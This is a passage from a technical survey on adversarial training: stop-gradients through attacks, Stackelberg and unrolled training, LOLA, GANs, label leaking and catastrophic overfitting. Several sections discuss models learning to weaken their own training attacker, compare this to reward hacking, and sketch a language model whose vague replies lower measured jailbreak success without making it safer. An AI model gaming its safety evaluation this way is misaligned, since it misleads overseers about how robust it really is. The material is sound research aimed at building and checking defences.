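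A later paper on the method, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), ignores the derivative because it takes a lot of computation, adds variance to the training gradient and hurts performance. The added noise could explain the poor performance, but a model that weakened its attacker would also regularise poorly, so the result is consistent with exploitation without being good evidence of it. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to attack models trained with and without the derivative using a much stronger method, and compare how far each group's results fall from those under the training attack.

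### Cost, and what current code does

The savings in computation and memory alone would persuade most trainers to make the cut. The attack uses a gradient, so differentiating it with respect to θ requires second derivatives of the loss. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and a network with ten million parameters, the matrix dδ/dθ has about 31 billion entries. Programs avoid writing it out by backpropagating through the attack's gradient computation, which takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. This normally requires keeping the intermediate results of every attack step until the end, so memory use grows with the number of steps. With the cut, a ten-step attack needs about as much memory as a one-step attack.

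Current software routinely cuts this path. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, computes each loss gradient without keeping the record needed for second derivatives. It also applies a stop-gradient, which PyTorch calls detaching, to the image at every step. ARES, another robustness library, detaches both the image and the gradient and updates the image with gradient recording turned off. Both libraries use sign steps, so detaching saves memory but does not change the training gradient.

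The older TensorFlow code in CleverHans ends its momentum attack, which accumulates gradients over several steps, with an explicit stop-gradient. The same routine can take normalised steps instead of sign steps, and in that case the stop-gradient removes a real reaction term. In PyTorch a programmer has to ask for second derivatives, but JAX keeps gradients differentiable by default. Someone who writes a smooth attack in JAX and forgets the stop-gradient will therefore train on the full gradient unintentionally.

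Recent research follows the same convention. The training method *ExGrad* (October 2026) attacks twice in each update. It alters the images with PGD, then alters each layer's weights by an amount limited in proportion to their size. It treats both alterations as constants when computing the training gradients.

### Estimating the reaction by sampling

All these cuts remove a derivative from a calculation. In most cases the attack still depends on the parameters, and a learner can measure that dependence by trying different settings and comparing the results.

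In the earlier toy case, FGSM chose an edge of the budget from the sign of the slope in the middle. Suppose that slope is θ, and θ is −0.05. The derivative of the attacked loss with respect to θ is zero there. At θ + 0.1, the attack goes to the harmless edge, where the loss is 0.2, and at θ − 0.1 it goes to the harmful edge, where the loss is 3.0. Dividing the difference in loss by the distance between the two settings therefore gives an estimated slope of −14, not zero. A learner that followed this estimate would raise θ until the attack failed.

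*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses sampling to train an attacker through non-differentiable steps. For each image, a strategy network assigns probabilities to the possible settings of a PGD attack: a budget from 3 to 15 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, a step size from 1 to 6, and between 3 and 15 steps. The program draws the settings from these probabilities and runs PGD against the classifier, which then takes an ordinary training step on the resulting images.

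Backpropagation cannot train the strategy network, because a choice such as the number of steps has no derivative. Jia and colleagues use REINFORCE, a basic algorithm of reinforcement learning, which needs only the probability of each choice and a score for how it turned out. Write ψ for the strategy network's parameters, a for the settings it draws and R(a) for the score:

$$\nabla_\psi\, \mathbb{E}[R(a)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\psi \log p_\psi(a)\big]$$

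The REINFORCE formula never differentiates the score R, so R can come from any process. Suppose the network picks a strong attack with probability p = 0.5 and a weak one otherwise, and the classifier's loss is 2.0 on the strong attack and 1.2 on the weak one. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to p is then 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. REINFORCE estimates it by multiplying the loss from each draw by the derivative of the log-probability with respect to p, which is 2 for the strong attack and −2 for the weak one. A single draw therefore gives 4 or −2.4. Both are far from 0.8, but they are equally likely and average exactly 0.8.

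The score in *LAS-AT* also takes the classifier's next update into account. It includes the classifier's loss on the attacked images and rewards settings that leave the classifier more robust and more accurate after one training step on those images. The strategy network thus learns how the classifier will respond, although no gradient reaches it from the classifier's update.

The estimates are informative enough to be useful. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.69% with ordinary PGD training to 53.58% with learned settings. During training, the strategy network shifted from using the whole range of budgets to using a few large ones. In a test on a smaller classifier, training took 1,378 minutes with the strategy network updated as often as possible, compared with 261 minutes for PGD training alone. Updating it less often cut this to 365 minutes and gave slightly better robustness.

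Jia and colleagues gave this ability only to the attacker, but a defender trained by reinforcement learning could use the same formula. For example, a language model might be trained to resist harmful requests from an attacker who sends a probing message, reads the reply and then chooses the main prompt. After a frank reply, the attacker picks a prompt that works 60% of the time. After a vague reply, the attacker picks one that works 10% of the time. If the model gives a vague reply with probability v, the attack succeeds with probability 0.6 − 0.5v. REINFORCE credits the first reply with the outcome of the whole conversation, so training pushes v towards 1. The measured success rate falls towards 10%, even though the stronger prompt would still work 60% of the time after a vague reply.

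In such a conversation, the reaction term is part of the ordinary reinforcement-learning gradient. A trainer could remove it by scoring each reply only on its own turn, which would have much the same effect as a stop-gradient, but the model would then no longer learn to avoid harm that builds up over several turns.

When the attacker instead computes a prompt from the model's weights before the conversation starts, reinforcement learning normally treats the prompt as given, which leaves only the direct term. To recover the rest of the gradient, a learner would have to perturb its parameters, rerun the attack on each version and move towards the versions with lower attacked loss, as the toy calculation did. Gradient estimates made this way get noisier as the number of parameters grows, and each one requires complete new attacks, so for a large model this method takes far more computation than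 differentiating through a smooth attack.

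## Letting the model anticipate the attacker on purpose

Developers release a model first, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a choice, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. A good leader works out the follower's response to every option before choosing. On this view, the reaction term is information that the defender needs, and a stop-gradient discards it.

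Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, write the defender's problem in this form:

$$\max_\theta \; u_D\big(\theta, \delta^*(\theta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \delta^*(\theta) = \arg\max_\delta \; u_A(\theta, \delta)$$

Here u_D is the defender's payoff, u_A is the attacker's, and δ*(θ) is the attacker's best reply to θ. The payoffs need not be opposites. For example, a spammer wants messages delivered but does not care how many legitimate messages the filter loses. If the payoffs are opposites and the attacker always finds the best reply, the reaction term is zero by Danskin's theorem, and foresight adds nothing to the gradient. The case for foresight is therefore strongest when the attacker has separate goals.

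One of their test problems shows how much it can matter. For a single coordinate, the payoffs are

$$u_D = -7\theta - \delta^2, \qquad u_A = -3(\delta - \theta)^2$$

The attacker does best by setting δ equal to θ. A defender who treats δ as fixed computes a derivative of −7 at every θ, so gradient ascent lowers θ without end. Because the attacker keeps matching θ, the −δ² term eventually drives the defender's payoff down without limit. A defender who anticipates the copying maximises −7θ − θ² and stops at θ = −3.5, with a payoff of 12.25. Training with a stop-gradient cannot settle there, because it drops the reaction term, the only part of the gradient that can cancel the −7.

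### Unrolling and the implicit gradient

To compute the reaction term, the defender needs to know how the reply changes with θ. Unrolling gets this derivative from the attacker's search. If step k of the attack adds s(θ, δₖ) to the current δₖ, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\delta_{k+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{d\delta_k}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial s}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial s}{\partial\delta}\,\frac{d\delta_k}{d\theta}$$

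The middle term on the right is the direct effect of θ on the new step. The last term appears because changing θ also changes δₖ, which in turn changes the step. In the test problem, a gradient step of size 0.1 moves δ to 0.4δ + 0.6θ. Starting from δ = 0, the derivative of δ with respect to θ is 0.6 after one step, 0.84 after two and 0.936 after three, approaching the true value of 1.

A program can differentiate through the attack by storing every step and working backwards at the end, which takes a lot of memory, or by carrying the derivative along while the attack runs. Naveiro and Ríos Insua show that this forward method needs little memory, but its running time grows with the number of variables the attacker controls. An attack on images or text usually controls thousands of variables, which favours the backward method.

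The number of steps also affects which θ the defender chooses. Naveiro and Ríos Insua used 40 steps, enough for δ to reach θ. With fewer steps, the defender optimises against an attacker who stops early:

| Steps unrolled | Defender's choice of θ | Payoff against the simulated attacker | Payoff against the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.72 | 34.0 | −26.5 |
| 2 | −4.96 | 17.4 | 10.1 |
| 3 | −3.99 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
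| 40 | −3.50 | 12.25 | 12.25 |

With one step, the simulated attacker gets only 60% of the way to θ, and the defender exploits this by choosing an extreme value. The payoff in training looks almost three times as good as the true optimum, but it falls far below zero against an attacker who finishes the search. Giving the simulated attacker two more steps removes nearly all the damage.

The implicit gradient avoids differentiating through the steps. At a best reply strictly inside the budget, the slope of the attacker's payoff is zero. After a small change in θ, the slope at the new best reply must be zero too, so

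$$\frac{\partial^2 u_A}{\partial\delta^2}\,\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial^2 u_A}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta} = 0$$

In the test problem, this equation becomes −6 dδ*/dθ + 6 = 0, so dδ*/dθ is exactly 1. A coordinate that the attack has pushed to the edge of the budget normally stays there when θ changes slightly, so its derivative is zero. The method doesn't require a record of the attack's steps, but in general it requires solving a system with one equation per input coordinate, and the result is correct only if the search has reached a maximum.

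Naveiro and Ríos Insua also tested anticipation on a dataset of 4,898 white wines. A producer rates wines using 11 measurements, and a rival alters the measurements to push the ratings towards zero. The rival minimises the squared size of the alterations plus c times the squared rating, so a larger c means a more aggressive attack. As c grew, the error of an ordinary regression rose, while the error of a defender who anticipated the alterations stayed almost constant.

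That defender knew c exactly. Suppose the rating is a weight w times a single measurement, and the correct weight is 1. The rival's best alteration divides the rating by 1 + cw². With c = 0.16, a defender who ignores the attack keeps w at 1, and the attack lowers the rating of a wine of true quality 6 to about 5.2. A defender who anticipates the attack sets w to 1.25 and rates the wine exactly 6 after the attack, but 7.5 if the rival does nothing.

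In this small case, a defender who keeps refitting w to the altered data, without any reaction term, also reaches 1.25. Naveiro and Ríos Insua compared their anticipating defender only with one that ignored attacks, so their result could come from training on attacked data rather than from anticipating the attacker.

### SALT: anticipation for accuracy on clean text

In *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied unrolling to language models. Their method, SALT, makes small changes to the vectors that represent words and penalises the model if its predictions change. The attack starts from a small random change and takes K gradient steps to make the predictions differ as much as possible. The training gradient then passes back through all K steps. One or two steps were enough to get the benefit.

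Zuo and colleagues mainly wanted better accuracy on ordinary text, with security secondary. They argue that conventional adversarial training can produce perturbations so strong that the model fits clean text poorly. To limit the perturbations, they let the model anticipate how the attacker will react. If the model learns to weaken its attacker, that is acceptable for their purpose.

They fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. SALT averaged 84.5, compared with 81.5 for ordinary fine-tuning and 83.8 for SMART, a method with the same kind of penalty but no reaction term. The SMART score comes from that method's own paper. For machine translation, Zuo and colleagues ran SMART themselves, and SALT scored 0.8 to 1.3 points higher on three small datasets and 0.5 higher on a large one. (The scale is BLEU, which measures overlap with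 human translations.)

These gains are consistent, but the reaction term may not explain them. SMART also limits how far each update can move the model, so it differs from SALT in more than the reaction term. None of the main comparisons keeps SALT's attack and removes only that term.

A simplified calculation suggests what the reaction term does near a clean input. For one coordinate and a small change δ, the penalty is roughly ½Fδ², where F measures how sharply the predictions respond. One attack step of size η moves δ from δ₀ to (1 + ηF)δ₀, provided that this stays inside the budget. Lowering F reduces both the harm done by a given change and the distance the attack moves. The direct and reaction terms therefore both push towards smoother predictions, and the reaction term is 2ηF/(1 + ηF) times as large as the direct term. Giving the penalty more weight could have a similar effect. But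 a heavier penalty would normally make the model fit clean training data less well, and SALT fitted it better than SMART on the two tasks that Zuo and colleagues plotted, so this similarity cannot fully explain what SALT does.

They also tested robustness on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to trip up language models. On the development set, SALT answered 49.3% correctly, SMART 47.8% and ordinary BERT-base 46.8%. The questions were written before SALT existed, so the result shows that SALT handles hard text better but doesn't show that it resists attacks aimed at it.

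SMART's translation scores fell as the perturbation budget rose from 0.01 to 0.5, while SALT's held steady over a wide range. SALT may have learned to cope with large perturbations, or it may have made its attack so weak that the size of the budget hardly mattered. Testing with a stronger attack on the same word vectors could distinguish between these explanations.

### Fast-BAT: putting the derivative back into a fast attack

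Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, did pursue robustness. They started from Fast-AT, a cheap training method that takes one sign step from a random point in the budget. To bring back the reaction term that the sign function removes, they replaced the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself. The attack in their method, Fast-BAT, is

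$$\delta^* = \Pi\Big(z + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\, g\Big), \qquad g = \nabla_\delta L(\theta, x + z)$$

where z is the starting point, 1/λ is the step size, and Π is the same projection as in PGD. This δ* is also the exact solution of a simpler problem, which is to maximise g·(δ − z) − (λ/2)‖δ − z‖² within the budget. That lets Zhang and colleagues use the implicit gradient. For coordinates inside the budget, dδ*/dθ is 1/λ times the derivative of the input gradient with respect to θ, and for coordinates at the edge it is zero. They then update the parameters by

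$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - r_1 \nabla_\theta L - \frac{r_2}{\lambda}\,\big(\nabla_{\theta\delta}L\big)\, H\, \nabla_\delta L$$

The matrix H keeps the coordinates inside the budget and sets the rest to zero. The formula leaves out second derivatives with respect to the input alone because networks built from ReLUs are nearly linear in small regions. Including them changed accuracy under PGD by only 0.3 points and made each epoch about a third slower.

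Fast-BAT accounts for much less of the attacker's reaction than its description suggests. Descent on the full gradient would set r₂ equal to r₁, but Zhang and colleagues set r₂/λ to 0.1r₁ to control errors in the second-order term. With their values of λ, r₂ is about 0.5% of r₁ at a budget of 8/255 and about 1% at 16/255. The attack's step size is also large. At 8/255, an attack starting from the unaltered image pushes a pixel to the edge whenever its slope exceeds 0.0016, and the reaction term then leaves that pixel out. The usual starting point z also depends on θ, because it comes from an earlier gradient step, but the formula treats z as fixed.

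They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and kept the most robust version from each run:

| Training method | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | AutoAttack accuracy, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | AutoAttack accuracy, 16/255 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% | 7.7 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% | 20.5 |
| Seven-step PGD | 81.43% | 47.05% | 61.55% | 22.99% | 121.5 |

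Fast-BAT was clearly more robust than Fast-AT at both budgets. Seven-step PGD was even more robust under AutoAttack, although its sign steps give the learner no reaction term. It took about six times as long as Fast-BAT, so Fast-BAT may still be worth using when training time is limited. But the comparison suggests that strengthening the attack can improve robustness more than letting the model anticipate the attacker a little.

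To isolate the effect of foresight, one would keep Fast-BAT's attack and set r₂ to zero. Zhang and colleagues varied r₂ at a budget of 16/255, but the lowest value they tried was 0.008r₁. Accuracy under PGD was 20.53% at 0.008r₁, 27.69% at 0.0125r₁ and 21.42% at 0.025r₁. The attack probably changed along with r₂, because three of the four robust accuracies in this experiment also appear in another one where the attack's step size changed with r₂. These results therefore may not show that a little foresight helps and more of it hurts.

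A third experiment varied the starting point z and kept the reaction term throughout. With the paper's preferred start, an extra unsigned gradient step as a warm-up, accuracy under PGD was 27.69%. With a uniformly random start, like Fast-AT's, it was 21.25%, slightly below Fast-AT's 21.83%. At this budget, the reaction term and the unsigned attack step together gave no advantage over Fast-AT without the warm-up, so a better attack may account for much of the gain.

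Zhang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks although inputs that fool the model still exist. They built images to fool ordinary networks and tested them on the Fast-BAT model, which classified about 78% or more correctly, compared with 48.67% under PGD. Strong masking could have made the model less accurate on these images than under PGD. But images built against undefended networks seldom fool any adversarially trained model, so the test would miss milder masking. A smooth loss surface around one example image adds little evidence against masking.

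The AutoAttack results are better evidence, since one of its four attacks uses no gradients. At 8/255, accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD by 3.64 points for Fast-BAT, 3.62 for Fast-AT and 3.58 for seven-step PGD training. If Fast-BAT training had made the model's weaknesses harder for PGD to find without removing them, its drop should have been larger than the others. The robustness therefore looks real, even if its cause is uncertain.

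Zhang and colleagues also argue that a budget makes the reaction term necessary even when the attacker maximises the same loss that the model minimises. This is not true for an exact attack, whose reaction term is zero both inside the budget and at its edge. Fast-BAT has a reaction term because its attack solves a simplified problem and does not generally find the most harmful input.

### Exploiting an opponent that does not look ahead

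Research on games between learning agents gives a clearer picture of what foresight does to a predictable opponent. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, a rule for an agent that expects its opponent to learn. A naive learner improves its own return V and treats the other agent's parameters as fixed. A LOLA agent instead improves its return as it will be after the opponent's next naive step:

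$$V^1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2(\theta_1)\big), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses that LOLA treats the opponent's step as a function of θ₁ and differentiates through it. That derivative is a reaction term in which the opponent's learning step replaces the attack. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping because the agent steers what its opponent learns.

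Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The average returns per round, with exact gradients, were:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
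| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The LOLA agent beat its naive opponent, but the naive agent also did better than it would have against another naive agent. This is possible in the prisoner's dilemma because both players can gain from cooperation. In most adversarial training, the attacker's loss is exactly the defender's gain, so no outcome is better for both. A defender who steers such an attacker can only make it do less harm in training, which can happen without the model becoming safer.

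Looking ahead can also make learning more stable when both sides do it. In matching pennies, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Naive learners with exact gradients never settled at this equilibrium, but pairs of LOLA agents did so 98.8% of the time.

LOLA's weakness is that it assumes its opponent is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this makes LOLA inconsistent against any other kind of opponent, including another LOLA agent. It calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting in turn. LOLA agents can also move away from stable solutions they have already reached. COLA tries to make each agent's assumptions match what the other agent does. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor, Stable Opponent Shaping, which mixes LOLA with a more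 cautious form of lookahead that has convergence guarantees. LOQA itself models an opponent that favours the actions it estimates to be most valuable.

Foerster and colleagues went one level further and tested an agent built to anticipate an opponent that used LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 an ordinary LOLA agent would have earned. They still expected that someone could exploit LOLA, perhaps with a global search instead of gradients.

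LOLA assumes an opponent that doesn't account for what the model will learn from the opponent's moves. This assumption holds for a simulated attack during training but fails after release, when attackers can choose other methods.

### Foresight in image generators

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to produce realistic images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Generators often suffer from mode collapse, producing only a few kinds of image. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) attributes this partly to the generator's failure to anticipate how the discriminator will respond. The generator's best strategy against a fixed discriminator is to produce only the image that the discriminator rates most realistic. Once the generator concentrates on that image, the discriminator learns to reject it, the generator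 moves to another, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" simulates K updates of the discriminator and passes the generator's gradient back through them. The reaction term in that gradient discourages the generator from concentrating on any one image, because the discriminator would soon learn to reject it. The paper tests this on images that each combine three handwritten digits, counting how many of the 1,000 possible combinations a generator can produce. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the average rose from 30.6 combinations without simulated updates to 65.4 with one and 327.2 with ten.

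One step sometimes made results worse. With a larger discriminator, one step lowered the count from 628.0 to 523.6, while ten steps raised it to 817.4. On coloured digits, one step also gave a worse match to the true range of colours at all three model sizes tested. Metz and colleagues suspected that one step made training oscillate.

They also ran a comparison that the SALT and Fast-BAT experiments lack. On a toy dataset of eight clusters, they let the discriminator take its extra steps but blocked the gradient through them. The version that kept the gradient did better, so the benefit did not come only from facing a better-trained adversary. Zuo and colleagues cite three later studies in which unrolling did not reliably improve GAN training. They attribute this to noisy gradients, since a discriminator has far more parameters than a perturbation has coordinates.

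Metz and colleagues say that training will push the generator toward steps that the discriminator "will have a hard time responding to". This can be useful in a GAN, because the generator can make the discriminator's next update less effective by producing many kinds of image. In adversarial training, the same incentive could favour a model that leaves its attacker with no useful gradient.

*Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* addresses this danger. A generator should learn to beat the best possible discriminator, but it only ever faces the current one, which may be far from its best. The method, called the Adversary's Assistant, adds a penalty to the generator's loss. If f is the quantity that the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises, and φ stands for the discriminator's parameters, the new loss is

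$$f(\theta, \phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_\phi f(\theta, \phi)\big\|^2$$

A large gradient means that the discriminator could still improve quickly, so the penalty keeps the generator away from points where the gradient is large. A rule for setting λ can stop the penalty's gradient from outweighing the original loss's gradient.

The paper measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. On MNIST, the penalty improved the best FID by 28%, even though the discriminator took one update per generator step and the baseline's took five. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the improvement was 7.5%. On CIFAR-10, the method matched the baseline with two discriminator updates instead of five. Preliminary tests on two other kinds of GAN showed no clear effect.

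### When a small gradient is good news

The Adversary's Assistant and unrolling sound like opposites, since one helps the adversary and the other makes its next step harder. To first order, however, they are the same method. If the discriminator takes one gradient step of size η, the unrolled loss is

$$f\big(\theta,\; \phi + \eta\nabla_\phi f\big) \;\approx\; f(\theta, \phi) + \eta\,\big\|\nabla_\phi f(\theta, \phi)\big\|^2$$

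This is the Assistant's loss with λ = η. The earlier formula for the unnormalised gradient step has the same form. In all three cases, the learner moves towards settings where its adversary's gradient is small.

Whether that helps depends on why the gradient is small. If the adversary's objective has a single peak and rises towards it from everywhere, a zero gradient means that the adversary has found the best reply. The direct term is then correct, so foresight has led the learner to a point where its training signal is reliable. Naveiro and Ríos Insua assume this kind of objective in their convergence proofs.

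Attacks on neural networks have no such guarantee. In the earlier one-input example, following the full gradient downhill led to a point with zero slope where the worst-case loss was at its highest.

GANs also have a safeguard that adversarial training usually lacks. The discriminator keeps its parameters between updates, so if the generator moves to a region where the discriminator responds slowly, the discriminator can keep learning and may catch up. A training attack normally starts afresh on every batch, so if the model learns to exploit a flaw in the attack, further training does not fix that flaw.

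Running the attack for longer makes it harder for the model to exploit, but if the attacker maximises the model's own training loss, a longer attack also reduces the benefit of anticipating it. Anticipation is therefore most useful against an attacker with different goals, provided that the defender knows those goals and simulates the attacker's reply to completion.

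## How a model games an attack it cannot differentiate through

Stop-gradients and sign steps keep the attacker's reaction out of the training gradient, but the model's parameters still affect the attack. If an update makes the attack weaker, training continues on weaker adversarial inputs. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from FGSM and similar one-step attacks.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on batches that were half clean and half attacked. The budget varied at random from image to image, up to 16 steps of pixel brightness. They compared FGSM with another one-step attack, which picks the class that the network considers least likely and moves the image towards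 it. Each network faced its own training attack in the test:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM network was up to 12 points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to choose a perturbation that increases the loss for that label. Two identical pictures with different labels would therefore get different perturbations, and a network that can tell the perturbations apart can infer the label without recognising anything in the picture.

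A toy model shows how an attack can reveal the correct label. The model outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of a score. One pixel is blank in every picture, and changing it by z adds −z + 4z³ to the score. The attack can change each pixel by at most 1. Near z = 0 the score falls as z rises, so FGSM sets z equal to the true label, +1 or −1. But at a full step the cubic term outweighs the linear term, so the change moves the score by 3 in the correct direction. A score that was on the wrong side of zero by 1 is now on the right side by 2. The opposite change would move the score by 3 in the wrong direction, but FGSM never makes it.

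Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label, but wrongly when the attack does not. They found that the effect vanished with attacks that do not use the true label, and also with multi-step attacks. The first result is good evidence that the extra information comes from the label. They believed that the network uses this information by learning to recognise a simple and predictable transformation, but they did not test this. In the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, too few to stand out against the errors that the attack caused.

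Removing the label from the attack did not make the network robust. The network in the table's second row showed no label leaking. But at ε = 16, a multi-step attack towards the least likely class cut the accuracy of a network trained the same way to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

### An attack that stops finding harmful inputs

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* examined Kurakin and colleagues' network, which was trained on steps towards the least likely class, and found another way for the attack to fail. If a network is flexible enough, one-step training has at least two kinds of global minimum, both with an attacked loss close to zero. At a robust minimum, no input within the budget has a high loss, while at a degenerate minimum such inputs exist but the one-step attack misses them.

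The paper compared the trained network with a standard Inception v3 at a budget of 16/256. The true maximum of the loss is unknown, so the paper used a multi-step attack to approximate it.

| Measurement | Standard network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the one-step attack, as a share of the loss under the multi-step attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
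| Average size of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error under the one-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error when a random step comes first | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The cosine is 1 for perturbations in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The gradient grew by 70%, which rules out the innocent explanation that training flattened the loss around each image, since flattening would have shrunk the gradient. Plots of the loss show sharp curvature close to the image, so the gradient there is steep but gives little information about where the loss is high.

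The attack in the last row spends half its budget on a random step and then half on a gradient step. It did more damage to the trained network than an attack that took two gradient steps (58.3% error), so a random direction was more useful to the attacker than the gradient for the first half of the budget.

An attack made without access to the trained network also beat the direct one. The trained network misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 26.6% of images altered using its own gradient, and 36.3% of images altered to fool Inception v4, a different and undefended network. An attacker who has the trained network's parameters can always ignore them and use the Inception v4 images, so the direct attack was missing harmful inputs.

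Training had made the attack itself worse, not just taught the network to cope with one style of perturbation. The most direct evidence is that perturbations built on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. On the undefended Inception v4, they produced an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations built on the standard Inception v3.

The paper compares the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. The comparison fits the outcome, but the network does not need to represent the attacker or plan anything to reach that minimum, because gradient descent on the wrong quantity is enough.

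Label leaking cannot explain these results, since the ImageNet attack never used the true label. The paper repeated the experiment on MNIST, using the network's own prediction instead of the true label in FGSM. One convolutional network had 3.7% error under the direct attack and 29.3% under a transferred one. The attack's share of the achievable loss fell from 25% to 0% in that network, but only from 49% to 16% in a fully connected network that stayed close to linear. This fits the theory, because a one-step attack is exact when the loss is linear.

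*Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) tracked the same kind of failure in a model training on MNIST. A measure of the one-step attack's strength rose at first and then fell quickly, and after that the model trained without useful adversarial examples.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that FGSM training can produce robust networks after all, but sometimes fails completely. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested it using a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

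| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unaltered image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Clean accuracy does not show which runs failed. Those runs were reasonably robust earlier in training, but their accuracy under PGD then fell to zero within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data), even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) stresses that the network overfits to the weak attack, not to the training images. The paper also reports the same collapse with a one-step version of DeepFool, a different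 attack, so the problem is not limited to FGSM.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a 30-epoch run in which, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM had been a good stand-in for the stronger attack.

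They also tracked gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The timing of the collapse varies between set-ups. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports it around epoch 13, and *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it after epoch 19. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that the network's outputs on FGSM and PGD images started to diverge at around 30 epochs in one case and 180 in another.

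Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network far more often and found that the main drop took only 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack declined from 0.79 to 0.32. Images the network had classified by a small margin tended to lose robustness first.

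After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step attack with small steps rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD defeated the network. Pan says the training attack had no effect by this stage, so the network was essentially training on clean images, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 worked up to a budget of 6/255. With a random start, it worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, at larger budgets than FGSM. Curvature would explain this dependence on the budget, because the error of a linear approximation to a smooth loss grows roughly with the square of the distance.

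On ImageNet, training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. This may have been chance, but repeating the experiment with different random seeds to check would have taken too much computation.

Wong and colleagues suspected that a random start helps because it makes the attack's changes more varied. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly plus or minus ε, so the network might become robust only to changes of that size. Consistent with this, when they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the changes it found tended to be smaller than ε.

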